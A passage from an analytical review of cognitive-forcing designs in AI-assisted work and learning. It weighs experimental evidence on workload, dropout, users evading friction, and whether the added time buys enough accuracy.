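| Score on later tasks | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |

Lead-and-Reveal took 82% longer than the ordinary version but felt like about the same amount of work. Trace-and-Predict significantly increased workload, though not mental demand or effort. It mainly made students feel more rushed, probably because they had only 15 minutes for each main task. The extra 6 to 13 minutes produced no measurable improvement in learning (p = 0.150 for scores on the later tasks).

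Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend Lead-and-Reveal partly because it seemed to help students judge their own ability. Students' confidence after using it correlated with their later scores (r = 0.26, p = 0.017), while the correlations for the other two versions were weaker and not significant. But with 42 students, a correlation of 0.26 would give a p-value of about 0.10. The reported p-value fits 84 observations, so the researchers apparently counted each student's two later tasks separately. The three correlations are also too similar to show that one version worked better than another.

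### When the AI saves more time

Friction had a clearer benefit in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). The experiment gave 78 novices up to 90 minutes to build an app for scheduling university courses. A third worked by hand, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third had to explain the AI's code before they could add it to their app. A second AI model graded each explanation and kept the code locked until the explanation was good enough. On average, people in this group had to explain code between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts each time.

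The group with free access to AI took 48.2 minutes, and the group that had to explain the code took 64.6. Both finished the app and scored similarly on automated tests. People working by hand took 88.4 minutes and completed only 42% of the requirements. The AI with friction was still much faster than working without AI, unlike in Chen and Gero's experiment. Free use of the AI saved at least 40 minutes, and explaining the code added back about 16. In the writing task, the ordinary chatbot saved little more than a minute, and every kind of friction added at least two.

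Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, introduced a bug into everyone's app and gave them 30 minutes to fix it. Of those who had used AI freely, 23% succeeded, compared with 62% of those who had explained the code and 69% of those who had worked by hand. At first, 72% of the people who had to explain their code found this annoying or an obstacle, but many of those who fixed the bug said explaining the code was the only reason they knew where to look.

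However, the repair test favoured the people who had explained their code. The software had prompted them to explain how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the app keeps track of), and the bug was in that part of the code. A bug elsewhere would better test whether they understood the whole program.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models by late 2026. Current models could build such an app much faster, but a novice would probably still need about as long to explain the code. The explanations would then take up a larger share of the total time, although the whole job might still be much faster than working by hand.

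### When questions make the work feel easier

Elenchus made writing more frustrating by replying only with questions, but a tutor that asked questions had the opposite effect in a much larger experiment. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. The participants tried each of three problems alone, then, depending on their group, saw the correct answer, read a general or personalised explanation, or chatted with an AI tutor that guided them with questions.

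The session with the tutor took 13.3 minutes, compared with about seven in the other groups. Yet people who used the tutor found the session less draining and effortful than people who read explanations, by 0.38 standard deviations on a combined score. Their frustration was also lower by a similar amount. They scored nine percentage points higher on later problems like the ones they had practised (p = 0.048), but no better on the other problems. The researchers had predicted that the tutor would make the session feel more demanding without improving learning.

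People reached the correct equation with the tutor's help after 64% of their mistakes, and the tutor gave the answer if they hadn't found it after six replies. People who corrected more of their mistakes reported less frustration. Elenchus never gave an answer, and its users had a paragraph to finish. The comparison conditions also differed. In the tutoring experiment, the alternative to answering the tutor's questions was reading the solution to a problem they had just got wrong, and nobody had a chatbot that would do the task for them.

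A smaller experiment by Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, compared questions with ready-made help. Twenty graduate students wrote maths problems and revised them with GPT-4o, which gave either two guiding questions or two rewritten versions of the problem. Revising with the questions took about twice as long and improved the problems less. Workload averaged 49.8 with questions and 42.3 with rewritten versions, but the difference was not significant in this small sample. Students could copy from the rewritten versions, so the larger improvement does not show that they learned more about writing problems.

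## Do people quit or find ways round it?

Hardly any published figures show how often people quit a task because of cognitive forcing. In two related online experiments, the dropout rate was a few percentage points higher in a more demanding condition. The gap was far larger in a field experiment at a retailer. Evasion is better documented, mostly among students using AI tutors that withhold answers. In one course, half the students switched the restriction off at least once.

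### Quitting, exclusion and evasion

Some people are missing from a study's results because they quit, and others because the researchers excluded them. People who evade the forcing stay in the results, although they may have done none of the thinking it was meant to prompt. Papers often don't distinguish between these three groups.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, defines dropouts as people who passed all the initial checks and started their assigned condition but never gave a final rating. Some of these people may not have chosen to leave. In one experiment, 8 of the 26 dropouts had received no message from the AI because of a technical failure.

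By contrast, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, reports a single attrition rate of 29.2%, or 254 of the 870 people who passed the first attention check. Of those 254, 186 did not complete the study, 41 withdrew their submission, and 27 were excluded for reasons such as a failed second attention check or a missing transcript.

Exclusion rates can also differ between conditions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one filter removed 207 of 349 people who had AI help (59%) and 173 of 318 who did not (54%). Rules against careless answers are particularly risky in studies of cognitive forcing, because forcing may cause the carelessness. In the meal experiment, someone annoyed by the 30-second wait might have started clicking at random. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who mostly chose ingredients not on the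 plate, so their rule would have removed that person and kept the people who coped with the wait.

### Why paid sessions keep almost everyone

All 24 participants in Chen and Gero's study finished it, although every altered chatbot made the writing slower and more laborious. The session lasted about an hour, in a lab or on a video call, and participants received a $30 gift card. Anyone who quit would have had to leave a researcher mid-session because of a chatbot they only had to use for a few minutes. Everyone also used all eight versions, so if someone had quit, it would have been hard to tell which version was the reason.

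*The Online Laboratory* (2010), a paper on running experiments over the internet, points out that people invest much less time in trying out an online experiment than in visiting a lab. Online participants are therefore more likely to drop out of whichever condition is more of a burden. The paper recommends strong incentives to continue, or an opening phase that is the same for everyone and gets them committed before they reach their assigned condition.

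These precautions make it easier to compare accuracy fairly, but they also hide a drawback that matters to anyone deploying the design, since ordinary users aren't paid $30 to put up with it.

### How dropout distorts the results

Extra demands can raise dropout even when no AI is involved. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), 3.98% of people dropped out when they only had to solve a probability problem, and 7.18% when they also had to do a memory task. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 155 of 169 people finished a comparison condition, and 145 of 169 finished a more demanding one. According to the paper, those who finished the demanding version may have been more patient or motivated.

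People also quit for reasons other than workload. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), some people discussed the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump with an AI that argued against conspiracy theories, while others debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. Both conversations had at least five rounds, but 32 people dropped out of the first group and three out of the second, which was about half the size. A forcing design that challenges people's judgement might similarly lose some who don't mind the work but dislike being challenged.

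Differential dropout, a difference between conditions in the share of people who quit or hand in nothing, can make a useless design look good. Suppose 100 people use ordinary AI help and 100 use a forcing design that has no effect on accuracy or workload. Each group has 60 patient people, who get 70% of answers right and rate their workload at 40, and 40 impatient people, who get 50% right and rate it at 60. Everyone finishes with ordinary help, but half the impatient people quit the forcing design. Among those who finish, average accuracy is 65% with the forcing design and 62% with ordinary help, and average workload is 45 with the forcing design and 48 with ordinary help.

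| People who finish | Ordinary AI help | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 60 | 60 |
| Impatient | 40 | 20 |
| Average accuracy | 62% | 65% |
| Average workload | 48 | 45 |

Because of who dropped out, forcing now appears to raise accuracy by three points and lower workload by three points, though it did neither. If forcing had raised everyone's workload by three points, the study would have found no difference in workload. A finding that forcing adds no workload is therefore only convincing if about the same share of people finished each version. Even then, the finding could be wrong, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

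### Lee bounds

Researchers can use Lee bounds to check how far dropout could have changed a result. They remove people from the condition with less dropout until both conditions have kept the same share. They can't tell which of these people would have quit the other condition, so they calculate the two extremes, once without the lowest scorers and once without the highest.

In the example, ordinary help kept everyone and forcing kept 80%, so the researchers would remove 20 people from the ordinary group. If they remove the 20 lowest scorers, that group averages 65% and the apparent benefit of forcing disappears. If they remove the 20 highest scorers instead, it averages 60% and the benefit grows to five points. The bounds are therefore zero and five points, and the true effect of zero equals the lower bound.

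The share to remove is the difference between the two completion rates divided by the higher rate. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, this was 6.5%, or ten of the 155 people who finished the comparison condition. Dropout alone could not have reversed the direction of either of the paper's two main results.

The method assumes that nobody who would quit the easier version would finish the demanding one. This is plausible for an imposed wait, but less so for questions that some people find interesting. The bounds also apply only to people who would finish either version, so they don't show how forcing would affect those who quit.

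Costello and colleagues kept dropouts in their main analysis and assumed that these people's beliefs had not changed since the start. Studies of forcing usually have no earlier score to carry forward, but researchers could assume that people who quit would perform as they do with ordinary help, or without AI. The right choice depends on which they would really use.

### A field experiment with retail employees

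*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher dropout in a workplace. The researchers, all Microsoft employees, ran the experiment at an AI training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company, and everyone had Microsoft Copilot. Half the 194 pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

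Of the 97 pairs with the protocol, 26 (26.8%) produced no document, compared with 4 of the 97 pairs (4.1%) without it. That is about 6.5 times the share and more than eight times the odds.

The documents that pairs did produce with the protocol were also worse, scoring 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 without it. To account for dropout, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, removing 23.7% of the documents from the group without the protocol. The protocol's documents still scored between 3.3 and 7.0 points lower, so dropout cannot explain the whole difference. However, an AI model graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher scores, which accounted for about a third of the gap.

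Everyone then did a second task alone, writing a response to three concerns about AI. In the protocol group, 55% produced no document, compared with 37% of the others. Lee bounds therefore require removing about 29% of the documents from the group that produced more, which is the 18-point difference divided by that group's 63% completion rate.

The protocol group averaged 18.1 out of 20 on this second task, compared with 17.3, but the difference was not significant. The Lee bounds run from 1.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher. With so many documents missing, the experiment can't show whether this group did better or worse.

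The protocol mixed cognitive forcing with other demands. Talking the plan through before seeing a draft is a little like deciding first, but pairs also had to coordinate with each other and get a video call to work. Of the 165 people in the protocol group who answered questions about this, 77 said they had been unable to meet on a call, 51 met but used Copilot separately, and only 37 followed the protocol as intended. The second task did not use the protocol, although the two groups had received different training for it.

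Time of day is another problem, because everyone with the protocol took part in the afternoon and everyone without it in the morning. Tiredness, technical trouble or people leaving early could therefore explain some of the missing documents. For the second task, the count also combines people who left the event with people who stayed but submitted nothing. The experiment is a warning about rigid procedures at work, but we can't use it to estimate a dropout rate for cognitive forcing.

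More than a quarter of the pairs using the protocol produced nothing in their half hour, but a questionnaire alone would not have shown this. After the first task, people with the protocol rated the experience at 3.50 out of 5 and those without it rated it at 3.38, which was not a significant difference.

### Ways round the forcing

Chen and Gero's logs of what people typed show in detail how some evaded Think Multiplier, the version that required prompts of at least 20 words. During development, the researchers had found that a length requirement alone was easy to get around, so they made the software reject prompts that repeated the same sentence more than three times. One participant then padded ordinary requests with long strings of repeated letters, and another kept pasting the AI's earlier text into new prompts. Both met the requirement without necessarily adding any thought of their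 own.

Some people avoid the AI and do the task themselves. One participant said of Timer Lockout, which hid the reply after 15 seconds, "I just wrote it myself." People who never request the advice also do all the reasoning themselves. The designer may have wanted this, but these users miss good advice. Researchers can identify them from click records but not from an average accuracy score.

Some students leave reflection questions blank. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, studied an online programming course in which students could ask for AI hints. Some students also got a reflection question before or after the hint. They wrote something for 81.3% of the questions about planning, but only 57.9% of those that asked them to evaluate their work. Students wrote better reflections when the question came before the hint, but they were less satisfied with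 the hints. In *SocraticAI*, Sunil and Thakkar (2025) report that over 75% of students using another programming tutor wrote substantive reflections.

When some users skip the exercise, the overall result understates how well it works for those who do it. If the exercise halves overreliance among those who do it, but half the users skip it, overreliance falls by only about a quarter overall. Leaving out the people who skipped it would favour forcing in the same way as dropout, because the diligent people would remain. A fair test compares everyone assigned to each version, including those who skipped the exercise.

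Students can also easily resist a chatbot that replies with questions. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI systems. Students most often avoided guidance by ignoring it, and less often by rewording their request or asking outright for the answer. In one biochemistry course, students first used a tutor that gave answers when pressed, then one that asked guiding questions until they showed some understanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, their resistance to guidance scored 0.156 with the first tutor and 0.326 with the stricter one. But the stricter tutor came later in the semester, when students were under more pressure, so strictness may not explain the whole increase.

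*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) suggests that students find it harder to do this to a human tutor, because they feel accountable to a person. The same feeling may have made participants more cooperative in Chen and Gero's supervised sessions. If so, people using these chatbots alone would probably evade the restrictions more often.

### Switching it off or going elsewhere

*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on how often people turn off such restrictions. In a university programming course, 885 students worked on three problems with a chatbot that explained concepts but would not write the code. A "See Solution" button removed this restriction. Half the students used the button at least once, and 14% used it on all three problems. Students in the lowest quarter of exam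 results, who might have needed the practice most, were twice as likely as those in the highest quarter to use it every time.

These figures may overstate how many students would switch off a restriction in normal use. The teachers had told students they were welcome to use the button, and the first problem included an instruction to ask the chatbot for code, which it then refused to give. Some students said they were just curious. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether more students would have left a milder restriction on.

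If a tool has no such button, users can open another chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned programming students to four AI assistants. Two only asked guiding questions, and the other two gave brief, direct help without complete solutions. One assistant of each type could also see the problem and the student's code. Of the students whose assistant asked questions and could see their work, 23% (7 of 30) said they had also used another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups. The group was small, and the difference was not statistically significant. The usual complaint was that the assigned assistant did not give enough help.

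The true rate of avoidance could be higher than 23%, because that figure omits anyone who went straight to another chatbot. Eastwood and colleagues analysed 132 of the 254 students who signed up, leaving out those who did not consent, did not finish, never used the assigned chatbot or had incomplete records. Counting these groups separately for each assistant would have shown whether the questioning versions led more students to quit or avoid them.

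*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) includes a teacher's account of using a chatbot that questioned students in a class of about fifteen. The teacher found that it worked very well for students willing to engage but was useless for those who just wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

Commercial products could provide much better data. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides users with questions and hints. Users can turn it off at any time during a conversation, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI promised a deeper analysis after longer studies of how students learn with AI, but there appear to be no public figures on how often people switch the mode off.

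## How much accuracy does the extra time buy?

Cognitive forcing helped people catch more of the AI's errors in the meal and alien experiments but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. People also lose some accuracy by rejecting good advice. Whether catching more errors is worth the extra time depends mainly on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

### The accuracy-time plot

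Swaroop and colleagues plot each design's average score on the vertical axis against its average seconds per question on the horizontal axis. A design whose point is higher and further left than another's is both more accurate and faster. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, says that one way of working "dominates" another if it is no slower and lets through no more errors.

In the second alien experiment, under time pressure, advice-first help (0.74 in 41 seconds) was faster and more accurate than both working without AI (0.51 in 44 seconds) and the mixed version (0.73 in 54 seconds). The decide-first design scored slightly higher, at 0.76, but took 55 seconds, so choosing between the two means judging whether an extra 0.02 is worth 14 seconds. Swaroop and colleagues prefer advice-first help here, which amounts to counting the 0.02 as zero. That is reasonable if errors do little harm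 but risky if they are serious.

The plots leave out the option of accepting every AI recommendation. In the meal experiment, people with AI help fell well short of the AI's 75% accuracy, so accepting every recommendation would have taken seconds and been both faster and more accurate than every design. In the alien experiment, it would have scored 0.70, slightly below both designs.

Extra thinking time is therefore worthwhile only when people can correct the AI more often than they make its good answers worse. Swaroop and colleagues found that the half of their participants who copied faulty advice least often scored significantly higher than the AI alone. Under time pressure, the other half did not. Sorting people by how often they copy the AI's mistakes would produce some of this difference automatically, but a similar pattern appeared when the researchers sorted people by how often they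 did so in the first half of the session and scored them on the second.

Jessica Hullman suggested in a 2022 blog post that the effect of simply interrupting people could serve as a baseline for judging more elaborate ways of improving decisions. The meal experiment included a simple interruption, the 30-second wait, and accuracy with it did not differ significantly from accuracy with the other two forcing designs.

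### Time per caught error

The simplest way to price a forcing design is to work out how much time it takes to catch one more of the AI's errors:

time per caught error = added time ÷ (share of wrong advice × gain on wrong advice)

In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues made the AI wrong on 25% of questions. On those questions, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 0.08 to 0.27, a gain of 0.19. If forcing adds 30 seconds to every question, each extra error caught takes 30 ÷ (0.25 × 0.19) = 632 seconds of added time, or about 10.5 minutes spread over 21 questions.

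This figure is imprecise because the gain is an average over three forcing designs, and only one of them had a wait. The 30 seconds is the length of that wait, not a measurement of how much longer people took, and the paper doesn't report times for each design separately. If the wait added only ten seconds, each caught error took about 3.5 extra minutes.

The gain is uncertain too. Given the published standard errors, it could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.27, which would put the time per caught error between roughly 7 and 19 minutes even if the full 30 seconds counted. If catching an error also requires choosing the best replacement ingredient, the gain shrinks to 0.06 and the time rises to 33 minutes.

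The alien experiment allows a similar calculation with measured times. In this experiment, 40% of the advice was faulty. Under time pressure, deciding first took 14 seconds longer and lowered overreliance from 0.59 to 0.44. People therefore spent 14 ÷ (0.40 × 0.15) = 233 extra seconds, or about four minutes, for each additional faulty recommendation they avoided copying. However, someone who avoids copying a faulty recommendation may still prescribe the wrong medicine, so this is not quite the time per caught error.

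### When the AI is wrong less often

When the AI is more accurate, people spend more time for each error they catch, because they go through the same procedure on more cases that contain no error. In the table, the 30 seconds and the gain of 0.19 stay fixed, and only the share of wrong advice changes.

| Share of wrong advice | Questions per caught error | Time per caught error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 10.5 minutes |
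| 10% | 53 | 26 minutes |
| 5% | 105 | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 526 | 4.4 hours |

The lower rows are probably optimistic, because people are worse at spotting rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's judgements reduced errors in most conditions, but not in that one, because most people made the same mistake.

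If the same happens with AI errors, the gain from forcing would probably shrink. In the meal experiment, people with ordinary help caught only 8% of the errors, so their rate could not fall much further, but the 27% rate with forcing could. If the gain halved to 0.095 at a 5% error rate, each additional error caught would take about an hour and three-quarters.

Lijo models how much checking makes sense as AI improves. He assumes that if there is an error still to be found, each further minute of checking is equally likely to reveal it. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten, while an error that is missed takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average only if the AI is wrong more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85% of the time. Above that level, each tenfold fall in the error rate should shorten checking by about 11.5 minutes. A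 fixed 30-second wait doesn't adjust to the error rate, so a wait that suits a poor AI could waste time with a good one.

Organisations often don't know their AI's error rate, and measuring it also takes work. If an audit finds no errors in about 60 randomly chosen answers, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is at most 1% takes about 300 randomly chosen answers without an error.

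A wrong estimate of the AI's error rate can let errors through. Lijo had an AI model review financial briefs written by another AI, 30% of which contained a planted error. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was following costs written into its instructions, so people might respond less strongly to the stated rate.

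### Subtracting the good advice people reject

The change in net accuracy is the errors caught minus the right answers lost:

net gain = (share of wrong advice × gain on wrong advice) − (share of good advice × loss on good advice)

Forcing also lowered accuracy on good advice by about five points in the meal experiment, so the net gain is (0.25 × 0.19) − (0.75 × 0.05) = 0.01, which matches the overall scores of 0.57 and 0.56. If that gain is real, 30 extra seconds for 0.01 comes to 50 minutes per additional right answer, compared with 10.5 minutes per caught error. But the difference was not significant, so the true net gain may be zero. When the full answer was scored, including the replacement, the average was slightly lower with forcing, so the extra time brought no gain on that measure.

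When an AI is right 75% of the time, a one-point loss in accuracy on good advice cancels a three-point gain on wrong advice. When it is right 95% of the time, the same loss cancels a 19-point gain. If the gain of 0.19 on wrong advice and the loss of 0.05 on good advice stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. At a 5% error rate, people would get nearly four fewer answers right in every 100. The loss on good advice might shrink with a better AI, because people who rarely see it fail have less reason to doubt it, but we can't assume it would disappear.

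People often override an AI when they shouldn't, even without any forcing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Showing people more of the AI's reasoning made them follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. They corrected 35.4% of its errors instead of 43.8%, but their overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Accuracy improved even though overreliance, which forcing aims to reduce, increased.

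*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a similar trade-off when an AI played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer. Overreliance fell but underreliance rose, whether the AI was accurate or inaccurate. In a third version, the AI supplied analysis, which reduced both overreliance and underreliance when the AI was inaccurate, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

Ghosh and colleagues also found no sign in their writing experiment that forcing made people reject more error-free drafts. The group that only clicked "Proceed" wrongly rejected such drafts most often, and the group with questions about assumptions did so least often, although the differences were not significant. The experiment should have favored forcing, because most of the AI's plans contained an error. The assumption questions made people more likely to change their minds about whether a draft was ready (p = 0.03), but did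 not significantly improve accuracy.

### If the number of cases is fixed

Some people have to finish a set number of cases however long it takes, like a radiologist with a day's list of scans. For them, forcing pays if:

accuracy gain × cost of an error > added time × value of time

If an error is measured by the working time lost to it, such as the minutes someone will later spend fixing it, there is no need to choose a wage. The break-even loss per error is then the added time divided by the accuracy gain. The table compares the decide-first design with advice-first help in both alien experiments.

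| Alien puzzles | Added time | Added score | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, timers | 14 s | 0.02 | 700 s |
| Second experiment, no timers | 3 s | 0.02 | 150 s |
| First experiment, timers | 17 s | 0.03 | 570 s |
| First experiment, no timers | 17 s | 0.01 | 1,700 s |

In the second experiment, deciding first under time pressure took people 14 extra seconds per puzzle and gained them one point over 50 puzzles. Deciding first was therefore worthwhile if avoiding an error was worth more than 700 seconds of work, or almost 12 minutes. This counts one full point of score as an error, which assumes that a weaker medicine does half as much harm as a wrong one. It also assumes that every second is worth the same, although a minute may be worth far more on a busy day.

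Health economists use the same rule to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. As *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains, they calculate the "net benefit" by multiplying the health gain by the value of a unit of health and subtracting the added cost. For 100 puzzles under time pressure, deciding first takes about 23 extra minutes and raises accuracy by two points, which means two fewer errors. If an error takes 30 minutes to fix, the net benefit is 60 − 23 = 37 minutes. If it takes five minutes, the net benefit is 10 − 23, a loss of 13 minutes.

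Lijo applies the rule to consultants who worked on a business problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per answer but added 24.5 wrong answers per 100, so using it was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245 = 47 minutes of work. For consultants who had GPT-4 without the guidance, the threshold was 49 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that trade. The experiment did not test cognitive forcing, but it shows how easily extra time can be worth spending when the AI is bad at the task. The potential gain was much smaller in the alien puzzles, where deciding first raised the score by only 0.02.

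### If the time is fixed

In other jobs the time is fixed and the number of cases varies, as in the 20-minute sessions of the alien experiment. Slower work then means fewer finished cases. Suppose everyone works at the average speed and accuracy for their design under time pressure:

| 20 minutes, with timers | Advice-first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Points scored | 21.7 | 16.6 |
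| Points lost to errors | 7.6 | 5.2 |

Advice-first users give about five more correct answers than decide-first users, but they also make about 2.4 more errors. If each correct answer adds one unit and each error subtracts k units, the total is 21.7 − 7.6k for advice-first users and 16.6 − 5.2k for decide-first users. The decide-first total is higher only if k is more than about 2.1, meaning that an error does over twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

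Even then, deciding first comes out ahead mostly because people treat fewer patients. About four-fifths of the reduction in errors comes from answering fewer puzzles, and a fifth from answering them more accurately. Once k passes about 3.2, both totals are negative, and people would do better to treat nobody. The calculation gives untreated patients a value of zero, which makes sense for a puzzle but not for an emergency department, where a patient left waiting may get worse. If waiting does harm, errors have to count for even more before deciding first comes out ahead.

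Points per session can also reward carelessness, because the measure counts correct answers and ignores errors. Someone who copied the AI's answer every five seconds would answer 240 puzzles in 20 minutes, with about 168 right and 72 wrong. Their 168 points would be far more than either group scored.

Without timers, the two designs are almost level, at 12.2 points for advice-first users and 12.0 for decide-first users. Deciding first is then better if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.36 times the value of a correct answer. The threshold drops from 2.1 to 0.36 almost entirely because of the difference in added time, which may be due to chance.

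### How far the sums can be trusted

All these break-even figures are calculated by dividing by a small and uncertain accuracy gain. In the second alien experiment, the scores of the three versions with AI did not differ significantly, either with timers (p = 0.45) or without (p = 0.24). Published scores of 0.74 and 0.76 could reflect a true difference anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, so rounding alone could put the break-even figure anywhere from about 470 to 1,400 seconds.

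Chance matters more, because with timers the standard errors are consistent with deciding first changing the score by anywhere from −0.02 to +0.06. At the top of that range, deciding first would be worthwhile if avoiding an error were worth at least about 220 seconds. At zero or below, it would not be worthwhile however much time avoiding an error was worth. Without timers, even the direction of the time difference is uncertain, so deciding first could have been both faster and more accurate, or both slower and less accurate. The untimed break-even values were 150 seconds in one experiment and 1,700 in the other, which shows how unstable the ratio is, although earlier practice with the timers also affected the second value.

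A confidence interval for such a ratio can appear to exclude the estimate itself. Barr, Guggenbickler and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, give an invented example of a cancer drug that costs $7,980 more and adds about eight days of life. The estimate is roughly $348,000 per year of life, but the 95% interval runs from −$372,322 to $102,390. This can happen because the drug might not lengthen life at all. As the true gain approaches zero, the ratio becomes ill-defined and its interval can become infinitely wide, according to *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*.

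Net benefit can be calculated without dividing by the accuracy gain, so its interval is still easy to interpret. Suppose an error adds 30 minutes of work. With timers, the net benefit of deciding first is (0.02 × 1,800) − 14 = 22 seconds per puzzle, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 57 seconds to a gain of about 101. The interval assumes that the measurement errors in score and time are independent, because the paper doesn't report how they were related.

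If an error sets work back by less than about three minutes, the whole interval is negative, so deciding first very probably wasted time under those conditions. Above three minutes, the experiment can't show whether deciding first saves time. The interval still includes a loss however much time an error wastes, because raising that figure magnifies the uncertainty along with the gain.

### Rare and very costly errors

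Defenders of forcing can argue that average accuracy doesn't reflect how serious each error is. In the alien experiment, every wrong medicine counted equally, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that some cases matter more than others, such as a patient with a life-threatening condition. A design could be worth the extra time if it prevented one disaster, even if most of the errors it caught were trivial.

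The arithmetic supports this reply. If 99 out of 100 errors waste five minutes each and the last one wastes 100 hours, the average loss is 65 minutes. That is well above the 12-minute break-even under time pressure, even though almost every error is below it. Preventing 100 errors at the rate in the second alien experiment would take about 19 hours of extra work over 5,000 puzzles. It would save about 108 hours, 100 of them from one error.

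But this assumes that forcing catches serious errors as readily as minor ones. If it catches only minor errors, spending the same 19 hours saves about eight hours. The people who decided first under time pressure answered roughly 1,000 puzzles in total, so at the estimated rate forcing would have prevented about 20 errors. If only one error in 100 is serious, forcing would usually prevent no serious errors in a group of that size, so even an experiment that recorded severity would need to be far larger to test the claim.

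Rejecting good advice can also be disastrous, for example if a doctor who has settled on a milder diagnosis dismisses an AI's correct warning of a rare emergency. By the meal experiment's figures, forcing helped people catch 4.75 more errors per 100 questions but lost them 3.75 right answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a 30-second wait on each question is worthwhile only when a mistake is as bad as losing more than 50 minutes. If following wrong advice is twice as harmful as rejecting good advice, the threshold for following wrong advice falls to about 17 minutes. If rejecting good advice is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as following wrong advice, even the shortest wait isn't worthwhile.

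## When would the time do more good elsewhere?

Cognitive forcing can improve decisions and still be a poor use of time if people could improve them more by spending the same minutes another way. The value of the best alternative is the opportunity cost. Under time pressure, deciding first took people about 23 extra minutes per 100 alien puzzles and gained them about two points. If another precaution would have gained five points in those 23 minutes, choosing forcing leaves people three points worse off than they could have been, even though it beats doing nothing.

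Researchers have tested at least four alternatives to cognitive forcing: spending more time on the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest, making its advice easier to check, asking a second person, and doing the task without the AI. None of these experiments compares all four with forcing on the same task, so any ranking has to combine results from very different settings.

### How a short delay spreads

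When cases arrive in a queue, extra time on one case also delays everyone behind it. Take an invented example in which one worker handles cases that arrive at random, 60 an hour on average, and the handling time also varies randomly. In a simple queue of this kind:

average wait = average handling time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

Suppose the worker averages 41 seconds per case when shown the AI's advice at the start and 55 seconds when deciding before seeing it, as in the alien puzzles under time pressure. The table shows how long a case waits before the worker starts on it.

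| Cases per hour | Design | Average handling time | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Advice-first | 41 s | 68% | 1.5 minutes |
| 60 | Decide-first on a quarter of cases | 44.5 s | 74% | 2 minutes |
| 60 | Decide-first on every case | 55 s | 92% | 10 minutes |
| 30 | Advice-first | 41 s | 34% | 21 seconds |
| 30 | Decide-first on every case | 55 s | 46% | 47 seconds |

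At 60 cases an hour, using cognitive forcing on every case lengthens handling time by a third and makes the wait nearly seven times as long. The wait grows this much because forcing cuts the worker's spare time from 19 seconds a minute to five, and the worker needs that time to clear the backlog whenever several cases arrive close together. If cases took 60 seconds each, the backlog would keep growing. At 30 cases an hour, the same design adds less than half a minute to the wait.

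The break-even figure of about 12 minutes per error includes only the worker's time. Deciding first also makes each case in the busy queue wait more than eight minutes longer. If a minute of waiting mattered as much as a minute of work, avoiding an error would have to be worth more than seven hours to justify deciding first. Waiting usually matters less than that, but in an emergency department it could matter more. The alien experiments could not measure the harm from waiting, because no puzzle got worse with delay.

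### More time for the doubtful cases

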